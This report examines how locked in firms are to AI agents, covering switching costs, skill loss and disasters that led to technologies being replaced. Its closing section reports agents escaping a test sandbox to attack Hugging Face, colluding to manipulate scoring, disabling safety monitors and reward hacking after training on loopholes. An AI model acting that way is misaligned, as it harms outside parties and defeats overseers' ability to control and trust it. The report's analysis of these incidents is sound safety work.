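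x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets software pay for a single request. Suppose a program asks a server for a credit report on a new supplier. The server replies with its price and the code 402, a little-used web status meaning "payment required". The program repeats the request with a payment attached, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and receives the report. Ordinary software could do this without an agent, buying a report whenever an unfamiliar supplier sent an invoice and passing it to the predictor.

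Firms also give agents their own identities, so that records show whether a person or an agent acted, and let them use part of an employee's access. The foundation notes that once a tool can move money, deciding who may authorise its use is a way to control financial risk. A predictor would also need an identity, but only permission to read data, so the wholesaler could keep its access system and delete most of the agent's permissions.

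### Training environments, workflows and prices

Developers train and test agents in simulated workplaces, where software scores how well the agent completes a task. The foundation describes one example, Prosus Vending Bench, a simulated vending business for testing agents, with six machines, three locations and 22 tools. When developers use such scores as training rewards, the model learns from the consequences of its actions, which LawZero's training rule forbids. Recordings of agents at work could still go into a predictor's fixed dataset as ordinary observations, but the environments would lose their main purpose.

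Automated workflows are more evenly split between parts a predictor could use and parts only another agent could use. The wholesaler's workflow might collect an invoice, read it, find the order, check the bank details, decide whether to pay and send the money. A predictor could use everything up to the decision. Software teams have a similar mix. In Schieferdecker's comparison of ordinary and agent-based programming, specifications become instructions for agents, test results become feedback and logs become a record of experience. Any successor could use the tests and logs, but instructions about when to act would be useful only to another agent.

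Some vendors charge for each completed task. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its agent Fin at 99 cents per resolved customer query. A predictor doesn't complete tasks, so its vendor would have to charge a subscription or a fee for each estimate.

Charging only for estimates that proved correct would give the vendor a financial reason to keep whichever version of the model did best in use, a practice LawZero's rule forbids. If the vendor instead charged a guardrail's customers for each blocked payment, it would earn more from false alarms.

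| Asset | Purpose | Could a predictor reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| UCP | Lets agents browse and check out | Partly, to look up goods and prices before a person orders |
| AP2 | Proves that a buyer authorised a purchase | Partly, if a person signs each purchase |
| x402 | Lets software pay for single requests | Yes, through ordinary software that buys data for it |
| Agent identities and permissions | Show who acted and limit what they can do | Mostly, with permission to read only |
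| Training environments | Score agents on finished tasks | Only as recorded data or tests, not as a source of rewards |
| Automated workflows | Carry work from start to finish | Up to the decision, after which a person acts |
| Pricing by completed task | Ties the bill to results | No |
| Data centres and chips | Train and run large models | Mostly, if the predictor is a similar neural network |

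A safer agent could reuse nearly everything in the table. The main uncertainty is whether it could reuse the training environments, because LawZero has not published its method for training one.

### Data centres and the hardware lottery

Much of the spending on AI goes into equipment that isn't specific to agents. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. A chip that runs an agent's language model can also run a predictor of similar design, so heavy capital spending does not by itself lock anyone into agents.

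Hooker (2020) offers a counter-argument in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the algorithms needed for neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks lost the lottery for decades because ordinary processors handled their many parallel multiplications badly. Progress came after researchers adopted graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

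Hooker thinks specialised chips now make it more expensive to depart from mainstream AI designs. Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on AI chips, which manufacturers have optimised for the operations in standard networks. When Hooker wrote, designing a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so a manufacturer would need to expect many customers before starting. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a way of generating text that may lack efficient hardware because chips are better suited to transformers, the design behind today's leading language models.

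The hardware lottery matters more for a safer design the more its computations differ from those of today's systems. Scientist AI should face little risk from it if Bengio is right that LawZero can keep nearly all of today's techniques. A safer system that abandoned neural networks would be in a much worse position. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, so capsule networks may have had other weaknesses.

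A data centre's finances may be harder to adapt than its chips. Agents typically process far more text per task than a system that answers one question, and providers mostly charge by the token (a word or part of a word). If a data-centre owner borrowed money expecting heavy agent traffic and its customers moved to predictors, the chips would work as well as before but might not earn enough to repay the loan. The owner would then have a reason to oppose the change.

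### How far firms have committed

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect from AI on operating profit. Firms that have gained little from AI so far will probably find it easier to give up, unless they have already reorganised because they expected gains.

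Spending is rising too. The Atlanta Fed (2026), one of the regional banks of the US central bank, reports that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. It multiplies the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees to get a rough national total of $280 billion. That total covers all kinds of AI, so it is an upper limit on what these firms planned to spend on agents. At the 2026 rate, a wholesaler with 50 employees would spend about $103,000 a year, probably less than it would cost to rehire the seven clerks it let go.

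Some large firms are spending money to avoid depending on one vendor. JPMorgan built a portal that serves more than 200,000 employees and can switch between outside models, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to work with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Such systems make it easier to try a safer model, but they are another investment that pays off only while employees keep using AI.

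*KI ist anders*, by asator, quotes a 2026 journal article on the AI market that describes the products firms build around models as "in their infancy, except for a few industries". If so, many firms have not yet built much that a design that arrives late would have to replace.

### How quickly customers change models

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. It found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. But the index measures only capability, and customers may keep using a model after it loses the lead.

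Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied how customers responded to three model releases between January and April 2025, using daily records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Use of each new model rose quickly and levelled off within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of competitors' models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly without visibly taking customers from any of the models Fradkin compared it with.

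Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that replaces his, adds data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It found that in any given month, more than half of the firms used only one model, and most of the others put over 90% of their use on one. The two findings are compatible, because an app such as the coding tool Cline has many users, who may each have a favourite model. Demirer and colleagues think most firms that use several models are experimenting.

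Firms seem to add new models more readily than they drop old ones, so surveys of how many models they use can understate their attachment to existing providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites figures showing that the share of enterprises using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81% in about a year. Over roughly the same period, only 11% of teams changed provider. Many individuals also use more than one chat assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users did, though the sample was unusually comfortable with technology.

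A new model can therefore gain a large share of the market without taking many customers from established ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates weekly use on OpenRouter in trillions of tokens:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Share of the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
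| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share fell sharply in the first half of 2026, yet use of their models nearly tripled. Their competitors, including the open models that the table groups with them, accounted for about 83% of the growth. This matches the economic models in which a latecomer does best among new customers. A safer agent could therefore spread quickly in a growing market while the older agents handled more work than ever. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, and the data leaves out firms that buy directly from a developer.

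Customers don't switch quickly for a lower price alone. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence but had less than 30% of the market during 2025.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that some customers also stay with the model that first solved their problem. About 40% of people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to a close fit between the model and the work, but the earliest starters may also be heavier users. The study comes from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both have an interest in the market.

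### What a change of model costs

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, found that few projects switched providers when their model was shut down, though this should be a good time to leave because they had to change something anyway. The paper draws on public GitHub code changes that moved projects away from retired models. Of the 2,236 changes that named the new model, 8% moved to another provider and a further 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest.

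The amount of new code was usually small, and depended on what developers had built around the model:

| Type of application | Median lines added |
|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 6 |
| Uses tools or agents | 63 |
| Searches a store of documents | 155 |
| Uses a model the firm has trained further | 693 |

These figures come from an automated search, which also caught some changes that were not real migrations. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the medians for the three more complex types were between 224 and 411 lines.

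Sumner's AI rewrite of Bun took 11 days from start to finish, an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day. At that pace, AI could write 693 lines in about 20 minutes. The rewrite is good evidence that large software migrations are getting cheaper, but most changes of model involve so little code that writing it faster saves little. Checking how the new model behaves takes longer, and many developers may be skipping it. Only 11% of the changes in Kim's data added a line that tests or evaluates the result. The wholesaler could not safely skip this check for an agent that pays suppliers.

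Checking may also be why firms keep using old versions beside newer ones. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that they stay with a version they have already tested and tuned their instructions for, but notes that a snapshot of usage can't prove it. Switching providers in the middle of a task adds another cost, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, and a new provider has to process it all again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) includes this cost in its model of prices. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price of $3 per million tokens, rereading 200,000 tokens would cost 60 cents with a new provider instead of 6.

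MCP makes tools easier to carry over, but *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the application still controls logins and the choice of model, and that an agent's stored memory can be expensive to export. A coding agent may also create new ties while removing old ones. In tests reported in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's ecosystem for a project's main file in 149 of 197 runs. In those runs, about 90% of the provider choices in later files were also Google. GPT-5.4 chose its own provider's ecosystem less often, with corresponding figures of 27% and 59%. A firm that asks an agent to plan a move away from one vendor should therefore check whether the plan ties it to another.

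### European limits on switching charges

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits how cloud providers can keep customers from leaving. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. It can charge for the switch, up to its own costs, until 12 January 2027, when the Act bans switching charges.

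These rules would probably cover a standard agent that a vendor runs in the cloud. The wholesaler could take its invoices, the agent's outputs and the related records to a competitor or to its own computers. But the Act lets the vendor keep its trade secrets, which might include much of how it adapted the agent to the wholesaler's work. The vendor could still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, because the Act does not count that as a switching charge. Services built mainly to one customer's requirements are exempt from the ban on switching charges.

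The Act would help equally with transferring records to a safer agent or to a predictor. It would not reduce the cost of testing the new system or of paying people to make the decisions that an agent used to make.

### Changing agents and giving them up

None of these studies measures how often firms stop letting AI act. OpenRouter records which model receives a request, so a firm disappears from the data whether it goes back to human decisions or starts buying directly from OpenAI. Of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, the 60% or so who had left by the fifth month could have done either, or chosen another model. Kim's 8% includes only projects that named a new model, so it leaves out any that removed the AI altogether.

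A firm can switch models completely without becoming less dependent on agents. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that Lindy, a startup that sells AI agents, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The move shows that a large enough saving can outweigh the cost of switching models, but Lindy's business was still selling agents.

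To measure lock-in to letting AI act, researchers would need to follow firms that had automated a particular decision, such as paying invoices, and count how many later gave it back to people. They would also need to find out why the other firms did not, since a firm might keep its agent because it works well rather than because leaving is hard. If 100 firms each changed models twice a year and none restored human approval, the existing studies could record 200 switches a year without showing that every firm still let AI make the decision.

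## Studies of lost human skill and staff

A firm can hand a decision back to people only if it still has people who can make it. This matters most when the replacement is a predictor, because people have to carry out its advice. If the wholesaler's two supervisors could no longer settle a disputed delivery, and the firm couldn't hire anyone who could, it could replace its agent only with another agent.

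A firm can lose this ability in three ways. Its experienced staff may get worse at the work, fewer newcomers may learn it, and the firm may lose knowledge of how its process runs, including the parts nobody wrote down. There is some evidence on all three, but hardly any comes from workplaces where an agent does a whole job. Most studies are of people who had AI help with part of a task.

### Doctors who had help looking

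During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do about it.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using this software. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

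A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
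|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, and suggest that the loss of skill may fade once people stop using it. This is the best evidence so far that skill can return, but it is indirect, because no study has followed the same doctors as they got worse and then recovered.

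The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after the software arrived, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden a decline there too.

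Like a non-agentic predictor, detection software leaves the action to a person. If the Polish result is right, replacing an agent with a predictor would keep people practised at doing the work but might still weaken their ability to spot problems unaided. The wholesaler's clerks could get used to trusting any invoice the predictor rated at 97%.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer)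 turned off.

The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. During the arrival phase with both aids off, they strayed from their course in only one of 48 assignments. They had more trouble with mental tasks that a computer normally did, such as tracking the aircraft's position or noticing a failed instrument. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five of 32 cases. The average error in those five cases was nearly 4,700 feet.

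Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered less while the automation was on tended to do better on the thinking tasks. An attentive supervisor may therefore keep more skill than an inattentive one, but the study can't show what caused what, because it had 16 pilots and no test of their skills from before they began flying with automation.

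*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach, in four groups that differed in recent practice. Accuracy differed significantly between the groups, and the paper concludes that automation erodes fine control.

The closest comparison to full delegation to an agent may be a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and ability to recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly. A clerk working on a disputed invoice relies almost entirely on the kinds of skill that declined. A supervisor who has not settled a dispute since the agent arrived may have lost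 much of the skill within a few months, even if typing figures into the accounts still feels familiar.

Aviation regulators deal with this by requiring recent practice. An American pilot who has been inactive for six months may no longer fly on instruments, the more mentally demanding kind of flying. A firm could set a similar rule. The wholesaler could have people process 100 of its 2,000 monthly invoices without the agent, which would take about 17 hours a month at ten minutes each.

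### Learning a job with an assistant

The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their work before automation took over part of it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what happens when people learn with AI from the start. In the experiment, 52 programmers did two short tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

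The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone supervising AI most needs. The assistant did not save significant time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

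How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a good deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

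These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. But the results suggest that a firm could keep some of the benefit of AI and some of the learning by asking trainees to explain the code they submit.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more damage than chat assistants, because a person who delegates to an agent doesn't even have to work out what to ask. They did not test this. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered a month later. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, so the study is more about experienced people learning something new than about beginners.

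*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why larger studies don't fill this gap. Records of AI use show how people apply the skills they already have, but not whether they are acquiring new ones. A firm's output could therefore rise for years while its trainees learned less and less. The paper claims only that the usual data would miss this, not that it is happening.

### Fewer beginners

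Trainees can't learn a job if nobody hires them to do it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

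Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. The decline among young workers came from reduced hiring, while the rate at which they left their jobs fell. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

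Remote work is a rival explanation, because people can do many of the exposed jobs from home and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a measure of remote work developed by Lambert and Schindler. Before they accounted for remote work, young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Accounting for it reduced the difference to 15.2 points, so remote work seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

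Google economists blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026), but adjusting for them barely changed the difference, leaving it at 17.8 points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it much more, to 9.1 points, and with all three factors included it is 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the effect of education is hard to interpret, because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people acquire at university. They also found trends that began diverging before ChatGPT, and describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause.

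Whatever the cause, a shortage of beginners takes a long time to show and to fix. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 experienced workers, 50 retire each year, and a replacement needs five years of training. If the number of entrants drops by 19%, the shortage doesn't show for the first five years, because people hired earlier are still finishing their training. After ten years, the occupation is short of about 48 experienced workers. Even if employers then restore normal hiring, the shortage doubles to about 95 over the next five years, because the smaller groups are already in training. A firm that wanted to stop using its agent during that time would have to compete for the remaining experienced workers.

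### Code that nobody has read

When agents do more of the work, the people who remain also have less time to understand each piece of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews.

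By April 2026 the company had roughly met its target, and it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. This study comes closest to full delegation of those covered here, although developers still submitted the changes and were answerable for them. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
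|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review containing a human's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more code than before, but not nearly enough to keep up with the growing number of changes. At the start, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, roughly nine times as many as at the start.

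Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that these measures could miss slower damage. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on AI spending.

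The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap vanished after adjustment for how much each person contributed, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% before coding agents arrived to below 30%. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

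Code review matters for lock-in because it is one of the main ways programmers learn how their colleagues' code works. If the wholesaler's agent had written the code linking the firm's mailbox to its accounts, and nobody had read it, the firm would have working software that no employee could explain. It could ask another agent to explain or rewrite the code, but it would have trouble telling whether the result was right.

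### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, is the best-known company to reverse course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

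Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts much faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The staff union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged whether it needed the jobs, and let the affected staff keep them.

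Neither company announced what its reversal cost, but these cases show that firms can bring people back within weeks or months when the work is common and the people are still available. Customer service is a favourable example because many people have done it and new recruits can learn it fairly quickly. Both companies also kept using AI, so neither had to manage without it. News outlets seldom report on firms that want to reverse course but can't, so reversal may look easier than it is.

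### How long each loss would last

No study has timed a full recovery from any of these losses, so the periods here are judgements based on the evidence above.

| What the firm has lost | Can it recover? | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of experienced staff who still work there | Probably, with practice | Weeks to months |
| Supply of trained entrants | Yes, while experienced people remain to teach them | The length of the training, often years |
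| Written knowledge of the process | Yes, if the firm kept its records | Days to weeks |
| Unwritten knowledge of the process | Only from people who remember, or by trial and error | Months to years, and some of it may never return |

The estimate for experienced staff relies on the Norwegian trial and would be too optimistic for people who had not done the work at all for several years. The estimate for entrants varies widely by job. The wholesaler could probably train an invoice clerk in a few months, whereas a hospital needs years to train a specialist.

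The evidence on process knowledge is the weakest, since none of these studies measured it directly. An agent may improve the written part of this knowledge, because it can log every step it takes, which busy clerks seldom did. But a log showing that the agent paid a supplier late doesn't record that the supplier agreed to this by phone years ago. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on this kind of unwritten knowledge, so employers seem to value it. People mostly acquire it through practice and from senior colleagues, often in the junior jobs that firms are now filling less often.

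Each loss also makes the others harder to repair. New clerks could learn the unwritten rules from the wholesaler's two supervisors in a few months, but only if they arrived before the supervisors left. If the supervisors retired first, the firm would have to hire people from elsewhere and let them work out the rules one supplier at a time, while the agent kept making the payments.

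## Major failures and whether they lead to replacement

A disaster could make firms give up agents they would otherwise have kept for years. If agents emptied hundreds of companies' bank accounts in one night, the wholesaler might decide within a week to hire seven clerks instead, despite the expense. But after many disasters, people have repaired the technology and carried on using it.

### Policy windows and focusing events

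In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments change policy when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, specialists have already worked out a solution, and the politics are favourable. He called such a moment a policy window. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere, so anyone who starts designing a solution after it opens will probably be too late.

According to *During Disaster* (2021), Kingdon thought that problems often need a "little push", such as a crisis, before officials notice them. Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, made the idea more precise in 1997. His "focusing events" are sudden, fairly rare, and either do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The public and officials learn of them at about the same time. Birkland (2018) argues that such an event gives advocates better arguments for the changes they want, but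 he is cautious about the appealing idea that a disaster makes the real problem clear and so speeds up the right solution.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. One oil spill shows how a disaster can lead to the replacement of an entrenched design. Congress had argued over oil-spill laws for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring tankers to have double hulls, which shipbuilders already knew how to make. But owners had up to 25 years to retire some of their old ships.

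Kingdon and Birkland wrote about governments, but a company's directors are in a similar position after an accident. They are briefly willing to spend money and accept disruption, and they can only choose from alternatives that already exist.

### Airships, the 737 MAX and CrowdStrike

On 6 May 1937 the German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras, and passenger airships never recovered. Nobody established for certain what ignited the hydrogen, but using hydrogen was part of the design. Helium would have been safer because it doesn't burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply and refused to sell it to Nazi Germany.

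Aeroplanes were almost ready to replace airships when the Hindenburg burned. Pan American had carried passengers across the Pacific since 1936, and in 1939 it began carrying them across the Atlantic in little more than a day, compared with two or three days for the Hindenburg. In the meantime, travellers could go by ship. Airships were also easy to abandon because Germany had only two in passenger service. Aeroplanes would probably have replaced them within a few years anyway, so the fire may mainly have hastened the change.

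The Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. After the first crash, American regulators let the aircraft keep flying and reminded pilots how to switch the system off. After the second, they grounded it for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, and pilots had to train for the problem in a simulator.

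The Airbus A320neo was a good substitute, but Airbus had already sold years of future production. Airlines with hundreds of 737s also had pilots and mechanics trained on them and a stock of spare parts. Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders for the 737 MAX, but most kept the aircraft. Some critics blamed the whole design, because Boeing had put larger engines on an airframe from the 1960s. Regulators blamed the control software and Boeing's assessment of it, both of which could be fixed.

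On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. CrowdStrike then added tests, began releasing updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

CrowdStrike kept nearly all of its customers. It reported a gross retention rate of 97% in January 2025, compared with 98% a year earlier. Gross retention is the share of revenue from existing customers that a company keeps, ignoring any extra they spend. Net retention, which includes the extra, fell from 119% to 112%, so customers were slower to buy more. CrowdStrike had also offered customers additional products on generous terms, which may have tied them more closely to the company.

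CrowdStrike's customers could have switched immediately to any of several competitors. But those competitors' products also ran in the core of Windows, so a bad update could still have crashed the whole computer. Microsoft made the main attempt to change that design when it began helping security companies move their products out of the core. A platform owner could similarly change how much freedom AI agents have without any customer choosing a new agent.

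All three technologies had some kind of substitute, so that alone doesn't explain why only the airship disappeared. Aeroplanes didn't need hydrogen and were soon available, and few people had to change anything. Airlines couldn't get enough substitutes for the MAX, while CrowdStrike's competitors were easy to find but shared much of its design. The MAX also shows that blame can shift when a first repair fails. The first crash led to a reminder for pilots, but regulators grounded the aircraft after the second.

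### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, and the model mainly responsible was not available to the public, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). METR, an independent AI evaluator, estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 took part in the attack. It concluded that they were working together to manipulate the test's scoring. METR also warned that some of the agents' activity had not been recorded and that it had used other AI agents to help examine the logs.

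Other companies reported similar incidents, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Agents had also attacked US government agencies' websites, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article.

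These incidents provide a weak natural experiment. Researchers can compare what people did before and after an event that no researcher arranged, but they have no comparison group of similar firms that never heard the news. The incidents also differ from Birkland's focusing events because many became public weeks or months after they happened, through company reports, and none was as shocking as the Hindenburg fire.

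### One mistake or a faulty design

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI recalls that it first saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning methods their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. Better isolation can fix a containment failure, but it doesn't remove the cause if training produces agents that cheat when a task is hard.

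Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how OpenAI had scored the July test. According to Financiarul's summary, an agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. It sounds like a mistake that OpenAI could correct by giving a lower mark for cheating.

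In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, including one in which it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This suggests that the problem may extend beyond a single faulty task, since correcting one scoring rule would not remove a habit that the model had learned elsewhere. Developers run tens of thousands of training exercises at the same time and rely on other AI models to monitor them. If one in a thousand of 20,000 exercises had a loophole, the model would have 20 opportunities to learn that cheating works.

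Bengio compares current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while relying on speed detectors to keep them within the limit. He told CBS News that drivers learn to slow down only near the detectors, and that clever ones might tamper with them. He would prefer an AI that resembles a driver who believes God is always watching and so has no reason to look for the detectors. The analogy explains why he wants a different training method but is not evidence that LawZero's method works.

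### Pauses, a shelved release and tighter containment

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It stopped some of the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the July attack and the company's plans for security, monitoring and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

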